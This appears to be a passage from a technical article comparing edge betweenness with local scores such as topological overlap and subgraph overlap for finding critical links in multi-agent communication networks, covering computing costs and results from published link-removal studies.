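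Suppose that in the graph with the extra link, 4–5 carries 100 messages and every other link carries one. If the operator enters these counts as weights, they are treated as lengths, so the busiest link scores 0 because the detour through 3–6 is much shorter. With inverted weights (one divided by the number of messages), 4–5 scores 14 and 3–6 scores 6. Even then, a tiny difference in length can have too much influence. Agent 3 is at distance 2 from agent 7 through 3–6 and 2.01 through 4–5, and the pair's whole point goes to the slightly shorter route. Weights must also be greater than zero, since links of zero length can create infinitely many equally short paths.

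### Agents don't have to take the shortest path

The formula assumes that messages take shortest paths and that every pair of agents communicates the same amount. This is reasonable for some computer networks, where routers choose short routes automatically, but agents follow instructions. If agent 1 is instructed to have agent 2 review everything before it goes to agent 4, messages from agent 9 to agent 4 travel along 9–1–2–4, and the direct link 1–4 carries none of them despite its score of 10. An agent may also send the same message to all its neighbours, or read a message and pass nothing on.

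Newman and Girvan compared edge betweenness based on shortest paths with a version in which a message wanders at random until it reaches its target. The two versions found similar communities, though the shortest-path version did noticeably better when the groups were hard to tell apart. This suggests that the assumed route matters little for links between groups, because a message from agent 9 to agent 8 has to cross 4–5 if that is the only link between their groups. The route may matter more for links such as 1–4, which messages can easily avoid.

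Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and the operator often knows where. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* describes Borgatti's approach, which starts from what flows across the links and how that affects the nodes. For an agent system, that means checking a few execution records to see which routes messages take before trusting any score based on paths.

Unequal demand is easier to fix, because the amount of flow can vary between pairs, as Anthonisse suggested. In one version of the nine-agent example, agent 9 holds the order records and agent 2 decides on refunds. If the operator counts that pair as 20 units and every other pair as one, the score of link 1–9 rises from 8 to 27 and that of 1–2 from 2 to 21. Both overtake 4–5, which stays at 20. The weighted scores better reflect the harm that a false message could do. But the weight of 20 is a judgement about the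 agents' jobs, and a different weight could change the ranking.

### What the calculation costs

The breadth-first search and the backward sweep each examine every link a small, fixed number of times. The number of steps for one source is therefore roughly proportional to L, the number of links, and using all N agents as sources takes about N × L steps. That is 126 steps for the nine agents and 5 × 10⁸ for a system with 10,000 agents and 50,000 links. The older method needed about N³ steps, or 10¹² for the larger system, and had to store values for all pairs of agents. Brandes's algorithm needs only enough memory for the agents and the links.

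The improvement was large. Brandes analysed a network of 4,259 drug users and 61,693 weighted links in 448 seconds on a 440 MHz processor. The largest part of that network previously analysed contained 494 people and took 25 minutes on a slower machine.

Recalculation multiplies the cost. If an operator removes 500 links and recalculates after each one, the total is 500 × 5 × 10⁸ = 2.5 × 10¹¹ steps. Assume a computer that performs 10⁸ of these steps a second:

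| Task for 10,000 agents and 50,000 links | Elementary steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 seconds |
| Recalculating after each of 500 removals | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 42 minutes |
| Recalculating until no links remain | At most 2.5 × 10¹³ | Up to 2.9 days |

The last row is N × L², the worst-case amount of computation for Girvan and Newman's full method. The actual amount is lower because later passes run on fewer links. Once the network has split, only the component that contained the removed link needs new scores. The searches from different sources are also independent, so the operator can spread them over many processors.

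Other methods save time and still give exact answers. Bentert, Dittmann and colleagues (2020), in *An Adaptive Version of Brandes' Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, note that earlier researchers greatly sped up the calculation for nodes by handling nodes with only one link separately, and by splitting the network at nodes whose removal would disconnect it. The nine-agent graph shows why this works for links too. Agent 9 has a single link, so 1–9 must score 8, and the rest of the calculation can treat agents 1 and 9 as one agent that counts double.

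It is now less clear whether a fundamentally faster exact algorithm is possible. *Into the Square (2014)* showed that computing the betweenness of even a single node in much less than quadratic time would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. For dense weighted graphs, *Tight Hardness Results for Distance and Centrality Problems in Constant Degree Graphs (2016)* lists a limit of about N³ that relied on a conjecture about computing all shortest distances.

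Both conjectures were disproved in October 2026. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) used an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's Claude to prove that about N^2.9995 steps are enough to find all shortest distances when the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. OpenAI refuted the logic conjecture later that month. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, disproving a conjecture doesn't make its consequences false, so Brandes's algorithm may still be close to the best possible for sparse graphs. For dense graphs, the new exponent makes almost no practical difference, since with 10,000 agents N^2.9995 is only about half a percent smaller than N³.

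### When cost is the obstacle, and when it isn't

For any system of agents small enough to draw by hand, betweenness takes almost no computing time, even with recalculation. A full mesh of 100 agents has 4,950 two-way channels, and each pass takes about half a million steps. An operator with a system like this has no reason to choose another score just to save computing time.

Computing time becomes an obstacle when the operator has to repeat the calculation many times on a large graph. This happens with long sequences of removals and with graphs that change faster than a pass can finish. If 10,000 agents rearrange their links every second and a pass takes five seconds, the ranking is out of date before the pass finishes. More processors can help in both cases, up to a point.

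They can't help when nobody sees the whole graph. Suppose one company runs agents 1 to 4, a second runs agents 5 to 8, and a third runs agent 9. If the second and third companies link agents 8 and 9, the score of 4–5 drops from 20 to 13. The first company runs agent 4 but can't see the new link, so even if it knew every other link in the system, it could not tell whether the score was 20 or 13.

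## Ranking links from their surroundings alone

The first company can't see the link between agents 8 and 9, but it knows agent 4's contacts and can ask the second company for agent 5's. Those two lists are enough to calculate the simplest local scores for link 4–5. *Finding important edges in networks through local information* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared six local scores that each use only agents within two steps of a link's ends. In the formulas below, k(i) and k(j) are the degrees of the two agents the link joins, and n is the number of agents linked to both.

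### Degree product

DP = k(i) × k(j)

The degree product gives a link a high score, and so treats it as critical, if both its ends are well connected. Holme and colleagues compared four scores based on the degrees of a link's two ends: their product, their sum, the smaller and the larger. They chose the product because it tracked edge betweenness most closely. The smaller degree also did well, which they took to mean that one well-connected end isn't enough to make a link central.

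In one of their six networks, which linked physicists who had written a paper together, none of the four formulas clearly tracked betweenness. Holme and colleagues left the reason open, but a likely explanation is that a paper with many authors links every author to every other. These authors all have high degrees, but there are many other paths around any link between them. The nine-agent example has the same problem. Links 4–5 and 1–4 both score 4 × 4 = 16, although cutting 4–5 splits the system and cutting 1–4 does not.

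### Topological overlap

TO = n ÷ [(k(i) − 1) + (k(j) − 1) − n]

Topological overlap is the share of the two agents' other contacts that they have in common. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low score indicates a critical link, because agents with few shared contacts have few short detours between them. If the score is 0, cutting the link leaves its ends more than two steps apart. The link is either a true bridge or what Kim and colleagues call a local bridge, and both score 0. A link to a dead end, such as 1–9, also scores 0, because agent 9 has no other contacts to share.

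The score comes from *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks* (Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues, 2007), which used 18 weeks of call records from an operator that served about a fifth of a country's population. The study linked two customers only if each had called the other, which excluded most telemarketing and wrong numbers. The network had 4.6 million people and 7.0 million links, and 84% of the people belonged to a single component. The strength of a link was the total time the two people had spent talking.

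They were testing an old idea in sociology, that people who talk to each other a lot tend to share friends, so links between separate circles are usually weak. The records supported it, as overlap rose with talking time for about 95% of links. *The Social Bow Tie* (2017) later found the same relationship among Indian villagers and in European phone records.

Onnela and colleagues then removed links in four different orders and measured the largest component:

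| Links removed first | What happened to the largest component |
|---|---|
| Lowest overlap | Sudden collapse after about 60% of links |
| Least talking time | Sudden collapse after about 80% of links |
| Highest overlap | Gradual shrinking, no collapse |
| Most talking time | Gradual shrinking, no collapse |

Overlap was a better guide to a link's importance than traffic, and losing the busiest links did the least damage to the network. This supports the earlier warning against treating heavy traffic as a sign of importance. But a collapse at 60% is weak evidence about the first few links on the list, which are the ones that matter to an operator with a small link budget. The average customer had only three links, so many links probably tied at an overlap of 0.

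Ties are an even bigger problem in the common layouts of agent systems. In a chain, a hub, a strict tree or a five-agent ring, no two linked agents share a contact, so every link scores 0. In a full mesh, every link scores 1.

### Bridgeness

BN = √(S(i) × S(j)) ÷ S(i,j)

A clique is a group of agents who are all linked to each other. S(i) is the size of the largest clique that contains agent i, and S(i,j) is the size of the largest that contains both ends of the link. *Bridgeness* (Cheng, Ren and colleagues, 2010) argues that links inside cliques mainly hold a local group together, while links between cliques hold the network together. A high score therefore means a critical link, and the lowest possible score is 1. In the paper's example, the largest clique has five members for one end of the link, four for the other, and three for both ends together, so the link scores √(5 × 4) ÷ 3 = 1.49.

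Bridgeness was tested on citations among 28,828 papers in a scientific journal. The similarity of each linked pair was measured from keywords in their titles and abstracts. The network broke up faster when links between the least similar papers were removed first than when links between the most similar were. Removing the links with the highest bridgeness first broke it up even earlier, although bridgeness uses no text. If the same holds for agents, an operator could find the links between groups without reading any messages.

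Finding those links doesn't necessarily show how to stop a system from working. Peng, Fan and Lü (2024) point out in *Network higher-order structure dismantling* that methods based on bridge links often leave densely connected local groups almost untouched, and these groups may keep working. After link 4–5 fails, agents 1 to 4 can still complete any task that doesn't need agents 5 to 8.

### Diffusion intensity

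DI = [(k(i) − 1 − n) + (k(j) − 1 − n)] ÷ 2

Suppose agent i sends a message to agent j, and j forwards it to all its contacts. The term k(j) − 1 − n counts the contacts of j that i cannot reach directly. Diffusion intensity averages this number over the two directions, and a high score means a critical link.

In *Improving the accuracy of the k-shell method by removing redundant links*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2015) introduced the score, which they called diffusion importance, to find links that contribute little to spreading. The k-shell method is a standard way to find a network's core by repeatedly removing the nodes with the fewest links, but it can wrongly identify a tight group whose links are mostly internal as the core. The researchers therefore ignored all links scoring below 2 when looking for the core, then simulated a disease on the full network to measure how far it spread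 from each node.

In four of the networks, a disease that started in the supposed core reached roughly 40% fewer nodes than one that started from the best spreaders. Ignoring the low-scoring links reduced the shortfall to about 10% or less.

Pruning links by diffusion intensity with a cut-off of 2 would remove every link except 4–5 in the nine-agent example, leaving the other seven agents with no links. Liu and colleagues chose that cut-off for networks with thousands of nodes, and they ignored the links only while looking for the core.

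### Second-order neighbourhood

SN = agents in both D(i) and D(j) ÷ agents in either

*Identifying significant edges via neighborhood information* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score that extends topological overlap to agents two steps away. Two agents that share no contacts can still be joined by a detour of four links if a contact of one and a contact of the other have a contact in common. For a link between agents i and j, D(i) is the set of agents exactly two steps from i after the link has been cut, and D(j) is the same for j. The score is the number of agents in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and a low score means a critical link. In the paper's worked example, one of four agents is in both sets, so the score is 0.25.

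The word "exactly" makes the formula miss some useful detours. After link 1–4 is cut, agents 2 and 3 are still one step from both ends. They provide the best detours, but the formula excludes them because they are too close. Link 1–4 therefore scores 0, the same as a bridge. In a five-agent hub, both sets are empty for every link, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Local and Global Information for Critical Edge Identification*, note that many links also score 0 in sparse networks, where agents often have few others two steps away. They suggest adding twice the second-order score to three times the topological overlap, with weights based on experiments. They explain that a low second-order score marks a critical link, but their worked examples put the highest scores first, so anyone who uses this sum should check which end of the list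 to start from.

### Subgraph overlap

SO = [agents in both W(i) and W(j), or 1 if there are none]² ÷ G

W(i) is the set of agents within two steps of i after the link is cut, including i itself. G is the number of agents within two steps of either end before the cut. A low score means the link is critical. The numerator is small when the two ends have few nearby agents in common, and the denominator is large when the link joins large groups.

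In Yu and colleagues' example, 13 agents are near the link, and seven of them are still within two steps of both ends after the link is cut, so the score is 7² ÷ 13 = 3.77. If no agents are within two steps of both ends after the cut, the numerator is set to 1. Without this rule, every bridge would score 0, regardless of how many agents are nearby.

### The nine agents, scored again

| Link | DP | TO | BN | DI | SN | SO |
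|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A critical link scores* | *High* | *Low* | *High* | *High* | *Low* | *Low* |
| 4–5 | 16 | 0 | 2.00 | 3 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1–9 | 4 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1–4 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1.78 |
| 5–6, 5–7, 5–8 | 12 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2–4, 3–4 | 12 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.78 |
| 1–2, 1–3 | 12 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 4.17 |
| 6–7, 6–8, 7–8 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 5.00 |
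| 2–3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 6.00 |

Degree product is too high for links between busy agents in the same group, so it ties 4–5 with 1–4. Topological overlap doesn't account for how many agents are on each side of a link, so it ties 4–5 with the dead-end link 1–9. If the operator instead ranks links by overlap and breaks ties by degree product, 4–5 comes first, 1–9 second and 1–4 third, which matches the order of damage measured by inverse path length.

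Diffusion intensity combines the same two ingredients by adding the degrees and subtracting the shared contacts. Bridgeness and subgraph overlap also give high scores to links that join large groups with few alternatives. All three ranked 4–5 first and 1–9 second, while betweenness ranked 1–4 second. The weighted sum from Zhao, Luo and colleagues only reduces the six-way tie in the second-order column to a tie between the two bridges. It can't separate them because both of its terms are 0 for each.

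A harder test is the tree of 15 agents described earlier, where cutting a link does more damage the closer it is to the top. Topological overlap, bridgeness and the second-order score give all 14 links the same score. Degree product and diffusion intensity wrongly rank the middle links first; degree product gives 6 to the top links, 9 to the middle ones and 3 to the bottom ones. Only subgraph overlap gets the order right, with scores of 1/11, 1/9 and 1/6 from top to bottom. But it uses only the network within two steps of a link. In a long enough chain, it gives the middle link the same score as most of the others, although cutting the middle link does the most damage.

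As expected, the four scores that use only agents one step away do not change when the link between agents 8 and 9 is added. The second-order score of 4–5 changes too much, from 0, the most critical value possible, to 1, the least critical, because agent 9 is now the only agent two steps from either end and is two steps from both. Subgraph overlap uses the same information but stays at 1/9, because its formula treats one shared agent the same as none. By comparison, the betweenness of 4–5 falls from 20 to 13.

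All six formulas also ignore direction. Suppose agent A sends messages to B and C, and B sends messages to C. If the operator ignores direction, C counts as a shared contact of A and B, and the link from A to B has the maximum overlap of 1. But C can't send anything to B, so A has no other way to reach B. For one-way links, it would be safer to count a shared contact only if it can receive messages from the sender and pass them on to the receiver.

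### Six scores on nine networks

Yu and colleagues ranked the links of one artificial and eight real networks by each score, removed them in order, and calculated robustness R. A lower R means that removing links in that order broke the network faster.

| Network | DP | TO | BN | DI | SN | SO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scale-free network | 0.825 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.627 |
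| Scientific citations | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.147 |
| University email | 0.809 | 0.553 | 0.641 | 0.762 | 0.523 | 0.469 |
| Western US power grid | 0.242 | 0.265 | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.257 | 0.169 |
| US air traffic control | 0.564 | 0.504 | 0.524 | 0.565 | 0.458 | 0.445 |
| Proteins | 0.700 | 0.538 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.405 | 0.369 |
| Words in *David Copperfield* | 0.801 | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.782 | 0.594 | 0.511 |
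| Sexual contacts | 0.598 | 0.557 | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.557 | 0.343 |
| US airports | 0.894 | 0.285 | 0.346 | 0.724 | 0.334 | 0.250 |

Subgraph overlap had the lowest R on all nine networks, though sometimes by a small margin. Degree product had the highest on seven. On US airports, degree product did almost as badly as possible, because a network with 1,574 airports and 17,215 links can't have an R above about 0.95, even if the removals keep the airports connected for as long as they can. Links between major airports have high degree products, but they are the easiest to replace because major airports share many destinations.

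The power grid shows the weakness of topological overlap. Averaged over the whole removal, Yu and colleagues found that overlap broke the grid into more pieces than any other score, yet it also had the highest R. This is expected of a score that can't distinguish major bridges from dead ends, because cutting off many small pieces barely shrinks the largest component.

In the sexual-contact network, topological overlap and the second-order score have identical results, and they match to four decimal places on the two other damage measures that Yu and colleagues used. The network has no triangles, so every link has an overlap of 0. The second-order score is probably also 0 for every link, as it would be if every contact were between a man and a woman. If so, the links were removed in the same arbitrary order under both scores, and degree product and diffusion intensity did worse than that arbitrary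 order.

These results make subgraph overlap the best default among the six, but they don't show that it can replace betweenness, which Yu and colleagues did not include in the comparison. They considered betweenness too slow for large networks, but their largest had 16,730 nodes and 39,044 links, so one pass would take about seven seconds at the speed assumed earlier. They were also testing a score of their own.

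### What the scores cost and who can compute them

The table compares the scores for a system with 10,000 agents and 50,000 links, which gives an average degree of 10. As before, the assumed computing speed is 10⁸ steps a second.

| Score | Approximate steps | Time | What the two ends need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree product | 5 × 10⁴ | 0.0005 seconds | How many contacts each has |
| Topological overlap, diffusion intensity | 5 × 10⁵ | 0.005 seconds | Each other's contacts |
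| Second-order neighbourhood, subgraph overlap | 5 × 10⁶ | 0.05 seconds | Their contacts' contacts |
| Bridgeness | Depends on the cliques | Varies | Which of their contacts are linked to each other |
| Edge betweenness, one pass | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 seconds | The whole graph |

Degree product takes one multiplication per link. Topological overlap and diffusion intensity compare two lists of about ten contacts. For subgraph overlap, Yu and colleagues give a running time proportional to the number of links times the square of the average degree, because each contact has contacts of its own. For the second-order score, Zhao, Luo and colleagues give a shorter time, proportional to the number of links times the average degree, but this seems realistic only if somebody has already listed the agents two steps away.

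Subgraph overlap is about 100 times faster to compute than betweenness here, but for a single ranking that saves only five seconds. The difference matters more if the operator rescores every link after each of 500 removals, which would take about 25 seconds with subgraph overlap and 42 minutes with betweenness. Subgraph overlap could take much less time than that, because removing a link changes only the scores of nearby links.

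Estimates based on average degree understate the work of comparing contact lists in systems with hubs. A hub's long list is compared once for each of its links, so the total work grows with the sum of the squared degrees. In Yu and colleagues' protein network, that sum is nearly ten times what it would be if every protein had the same number of links.

Bridgeness is the score whose computing time is hardest to predict. Ten contacts form 1,024 possible groups, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 50 contacts form about 10¹⁵. Good algorithms skip nearly all of these groups, and a full mesh is easy because every agent belongs to the same clique. Systems with many links but no obvious cliques are difficult, and no known method is guaranteed to be fast on them.

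When no operator sees the whole graph, the main consideration is how much information the agents have to share. Agent 4 needs only a single number from agent 5 to calculate the degree product of link 4–5. For topological overlap or diffusion intensity, it needs agent 5's contact list. Bridgeness also requires agent 5 to disclose which of its contacts are linked to each other. For the two scores that extend two steps out, agent 5 has to collect contact lists from agents 6, 7 and 8 and pass them on. Agent 8's list would reveal its link to agent 9, which the second company may not want to disclose.

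The answers may also be false. An attacker who controls agent 5 could have it claim links to agents 1, 2 and 3, which would raise the overlap of 4–5 from 0 to 0.5 and make the link look no more critical than 1–4. Agent 4 can catch this particular lie by asking agents 1, 2 and 3 whether those links exist.

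## Can local scores replace betweenness?

Subgraph overlap did best of the six local scores, but that comparison left out betweenness. The results of studies that tested local scores directly against betweenness seem to conflict. Betweenness nearly always beats degree product but often loses to scores based on shared contacts. In most of those losses, however, links were ranked by betweenness in a single pass.

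### Degree product against betweenness

Holme and colleagues removed links from two real networks and four kinds of artificial network. They ranked the links by degree product or by betweenness, with and without recalculation. The table shows the size of the largest component and, in brackets, the average inverse path length after they had cut 1% of the links, both as a share of the original value.

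| Network | Degree product, one-pass | Degree product, recalculated | Betweenness, one-pass | Betweenness, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | 100% (83%) | 100% (82%) | 93% (74%) | 68% (51%) |
| Scientific collaboration | 100% (98%) | 100% (95%) | 98% (92%) | 95% (88%) |
| Small-world model | 100% (89%) | 100% (92%) | 100% (65%) | 100% (54%) |
| Clustered scale-free model | 100% (93%) | 100% (93%) | 100% (94%) | 100% (93%) |
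| Scale-free model | 100% (98%) | 100% (98%) | 100% (98%) | 100% (98%) |
| Random model | 99% (99%) | 100% (99%) | 99% (99%) | 100% (99%) |

In the Internet network, 1% is about 43 links. Cutting the 43 links selected by recalculated betweenness disconnected nearly a third of the largest component, while cutting the 43 with the highest degree products disconnected almost none of it.

Recalculating degree product after each cut barely improved the ranking, and on the small-world model it made the ranking slightly worse. Removing a link lowers the degrees at both its ends, so the next cut is usually elsewhere and the damage stays spread out. On the random model, the largest component stayed almost intact until about 70% of the links were gone. Holme and colleagues explain that the bridges in such a network don't necessarily join well-connected nodes, so the ranking cuts other links first and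 leaves long chains that keep the network connected.

The last three rows show almost no difference between the rankings. In those networks, removing the top 1% of links did little harm under any ranking, so a better score had little room to improve the result. The similarity therefore doesn't mean that a quick-to-compute score is good enough for such networks. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* reports a similar result for removing nodes. In that 2026 study, seven ranking methods produced almost identical curves on two families of artificial networks, although all seven clearly beat random removal.

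In *Edge vulnerability in neural and metabolic networks*, Kaiser and Hilgetag tested how well scores predict the damage from losing a single link. They used seven real networks, including brain connections in monkeys and cats, chemical reactions in cells, and German motorways. They measured damage as the change in average path length when only that link was missing. A close relative of edge betweenness had a correlation with damage of 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.04 to 0.31 for degree product.

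This design tests betweenness fairly, because every cut starts from the intact network, so the scores are never out of date. It may favor betweenness too much, since the measure of damage also depends on shortest paths. In random and scale-free model networks, even the betweenness-like score had a correlation of only 0.03 with damage. Kaiser and Hilgetag suspected that these networks lacked separate groups, so they built networks with three groups of 24 nodes and six links between the groups. Those six links had the highest scores, and losing them did the most damage.

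Zeng and Liu tested ways of choosing which links to cut in scale-free model networks with 100 nodes, recalculating every score after each cut. Cutting links by betweenness broke up the networks fastest, ahead of a local score based on how many triangles a link belongs to. Cutting by degree product did worse than cutting at random. However, scale-free models have few triangles, which put the triangle score at a disadvantage.

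### Scores based on shared contacts

Betweenness compares less favourably with scores that measure how many contacts a link's two ends share. Yu, Chen and Zhao (2018), in *Identifying critical edges in complex networks*, compared one-pass betweenness with bridgeness and the Jaccard coefficient on nine real networks. The Jaccard coefficient is nearly the same as topological overlap, but it also counts the link's two ends in the total.

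They ran two tests. In the first, they removed links in ranked order and recorded when the fragments outside the largest component were at their biggest, which marks where the network breaks apart. In the second, they divided the ranked links into 50 equal groups, removed one group at a time from the intact network, and measured how much less a simulated infection spread. A high correlation means that removing higher-ranked groups reduced spreading more.

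| Network | Links cut at break-up: betweenness | Bridgeness | Jaccard | Correlation with spreading: betweenness | Bridgeness | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 6% | 30% | 26% | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Characters in *Les Misérables* | 52% | 32% | 40% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Internet routers | 15% | 37% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Jazz musicians | 52% | 61% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
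| University email | 85% | 93% | 82% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Physicians | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Train bombing suspects | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| High-school friends | 48% | 47% | 61% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Hall of residence | 89% | 80% | 90% | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

At least one of the two local scores was better than betweenness at breaking up six of the nine networks. But an operator has to choose one score in advance, and neither local score did better than betweenness overall. Each won on four networks, lost on four and tied on one. The tie, on the physicians' network, is uninformative because the recorded break-up came at the first cut under every ranking. The physicians lived in several towns, so their network was probably in pieces before any link was cut.

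Betweenness predicted spreading better than both local scores on seven networks, and about as well as bridgeness on the router network. One likely reason is that each group of links was removed from an intact network, so the scores were up to date. Another is that an infection may die out on a long detour, which a measure of connectedness doesn't capture.

Zhao, Li and colleagues, who introduced second-order neighbourhood, found a much clearer advantage for a local score. Second-order neighbourhood broke all 15 of their real networks faster than betweenness did, as measured by a lower robustness R. Even topological overlap, which uses information from only one step away, beat betweenness on 12 of the networks, though degree product lost to betweenness on all 15.

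Zhao, Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with 12 real networks and three artificial ones. Second-order neighbourhood beat one-pass betweenness on 12 of the 15 networks. The table below shows the three networks where it lost and two where it won.

| Network | Average links per node | Betweenness R | Second-order R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota roads | 2.5 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| Rhesus monkey brain | 12.8 | 0.597 | 0.669 |
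| A Facebook user's contacts (Ego3) | 18.0 | 0.323 | 0.359 |
| Another user's contacts (Ego1) | 15.1 | 0.444 | 0.369 |
| Company pages on Facebook | 7.4 | 0.532 | 0.407 |

The results for artificial networks are best set aside, because the paper's description doesn't match its table. For example, the random network is described as having 20,000 nodes and a 1% chance of a link between any two. That would produce about two million links, but the table lists 59,991. This is exactly the number expected from the paper's scale-free model, so the rows may be in the wrong order. Second-order neighbourhood performed best on nine of the remaining 12 networks.

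The paper also proposes a hybrid of betweenness and two local scores. The hybrid had the lowest R on all 15 networks, but this isn't a fair test, since the researchers say they worked backwards from their experimental results to find its formula and weights. The formula also adds betweenness to second-order neighbourhood, although the two scores run in opposite directions. Anyone who wants to use the hybrid should first test it on networks that weren't used to set the weights.

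R values from different papers shouldn't be compared, even for what appears to be the same network. Both papers by Zhao's group include a network of yeast proteins with 2,361 nodes and 7,182 links. Second-order neighbourhood has an R of 0.336 in the first paper and 0.422 in the second, and betweenness rises similarly, from 0.449 to 0.530. The order is the same, but these changes are larger than many of the gaps between scores.

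*A comparative analysis of link removal strategies in real complex weighted networks* (Bellingeri, Bevacqua and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict these results, but it doesn't test the kind of local score that beat betweenness elsewhere, which measures how many contacts the two ends of a link share. The study compared 11 ways of ordering the links in six weighted networks. One-pass betweenness, calculated without the weights, had the lowest R for the largest component on all six. The local scores tested were degree product, a weighted version of it, and scores that measure how tightly knit each end's contacts are and multiply the two values.

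### Why the results differ

| Study | How it used betweenness | Local rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holme and colleagues | One-pass and recalculated | Degree product | Betweenness did more damage on both real networks |
| Kaiser and Hilgetag | One cut at a time from the intact network | Degree product, a shared-contact score | Betweenness predicted damage best on all seven real networks |
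| Zeng and Liu | Recalculated | Degree product, a triangle score | Betweenness won on a scale-free model |
| Yu, Chen and Zhao | One-pass | Bridgeness, Jaccard | Even at breaking networks; betweenness better on spreading |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | One-pass | Second-order neighbourhood | The local score won on 15 of 15 |
| Zhao, Luo and colleagues | One-pass | Second-order neighbourhood | The local score won on nine of 12 real networks |
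| Bellingeri and colleagues | One-pass | Degree product, tightly knit contacts | Betweenness won on all six |

Local scores clearly beat betweenness only when they measured shared surroundings and the betweenness ranking was one-pass. A plausible explanation is that one-pass betweenness goes out of date faster, because it can rank backup links between groups too low. A score based on shared contacts ranks all the links between two groups similarly, whichever of them the shortest paths use.

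Local scores work well if the network has clear groups with many links inside them. A common measure of this grouping is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's contacts that are linked to each other, averaged over all nodes. Kaiser and Hilgetag also tested a score similar to topological overlap. In the monkey and cat brains, which had clustering coefficients of 0.46 and 0.55, the score's correlations with damage were −0.40 and −0.34, so low overlap tended to mark important links. On the motorways, with a coefficient of 0.001, the correlation was −0.04, so the score was almost useless.

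Clustering isn't the whole explanation, though. Zhao, Luo and colleagues attribute the loss on the Minnesota road network to links between groups that form no triangles. But in the earlier study, second-order neighbourhood beat betweenness by its widest margin on a network of fruit-fly proteins, which had an even lower clustering coefficient (0.012, compared with 0.016 for the roads).

The length of the detours may matter more. A road junction in the Minnesota network has 2.5 links on average, while a protein has 6.9. If every node had the average number of links and no contacts overlapped, a junction would have about four other junctions exactly two steps away (2.5 × 1.5), and a protein would have about 41 other proteins (6.9 × 5.9). A score based on nodes up to two steps away therefore has many nodes to compare around a protein but very few around a junction. Betweenness likewise did far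 better than bridgeness and Jaccard on the power grid, which has 2.7 links per node.

The monkey brain has the opposite problem. Its clustering coefficient is 0.86, but second-order neighbourhood still did worse than betweenness, probably because it leaves out the direct neighbours that the two ends of a link share. When Zhao, Luo and colleagues added topological overlap to the score, R fell from 0.669 to 0.580, just below the 0.597 for betweenness. The same addition made the result worse on the roads.

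Degree product did surprisingly well on the road network, with an R of 0.264 against 0.285 for betweenness. This was the only one of the 12 real networks where it did so well. So a local score can work on a sparse network, but it's hard to know in advance which one will. Agent chains and hierarchies are more like the road network than the brain networks, and the scores that did best in most of these comparisons can't rank their links.

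### Bridges to nowhere

Betweenness has its own weakness, which is that it can overrate bridges that lead to only a few nodes. Helander and McAllister (2018), in *The gravity of an edge*, call these "bridges to nowhere". In one of their examples, four agents have five links among themselves, and a fifth agent is connected to one of the four by a single link. That link has the highest betweenness in the system, 4 compared with 2.5 for the next highest, even though losing it disconnects only one agent.

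In a connected system of any size, a link to a dead-end agent scores above average whenever the average degree is greater than the average path length, d. With N agents, such a link always scores N − 1. The scores of all L links add up to d times the number of pairs of agents, N(N − 1)/2, so the average score is d × N(N − 1)/(2L). Since 2L/N is the average degree, this equals (N − 1) × d ÷ average degree, which is less than N − 1 when the average degree is greater than d. In the nine-agent example, the average degree is 3.1 and the average path length is 2.06, so the average score is 5.3, while link 1–9 scores 8.

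Local scores don't necessarily avoid the problem, since topological overlap and second-order neighbourhood can't tell major bridges from dead ends.

Helander and McAllister suggest finding these bridges by removing links that lead to an agent with no other link, and repeating until none remain. This quickly clears dead ends and short branches, but it also removes every link in a chain or a hierarchy, including those in the middle that hold the system together. It is safer to count the agents each bridge cuts off and set a minimum, such as three. Even then, an operator should check what the small side does before ignoring it, since a lone agent may hold the order records.

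The 2-core is what remains after this clearing, and a simple score may work better inside it. In *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026) started with a global score that finds links important to the loops in a network but takes a lot of computation. They replaced it with the sum of the degrees at a link's two ends, counting only links in the 2-core and recalculating after every cut. This simpler score broke up networks in a broadly similar way.

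In the nine-agent example, the clearing removes only the link 1–9. If degrees count only links within the 2-core, 4–5 scores 8 and every other link scores 7 or less. With full degrees, 4–5 would tie with 1–4. The method isn't strictly local, because an agent may have to wait for information from the far end of a long branch before it knows whether it belongs to the 2-core. The method also can't rank the links in a tree, which has no 2-core.

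### What no local score can see

Suppose a score uses only the agents within r steps of either end of a link, and the links among those agents. Whatever its formula, the score cannot distinguish a bridge from a link on a ring of 2r + 3 or more links.

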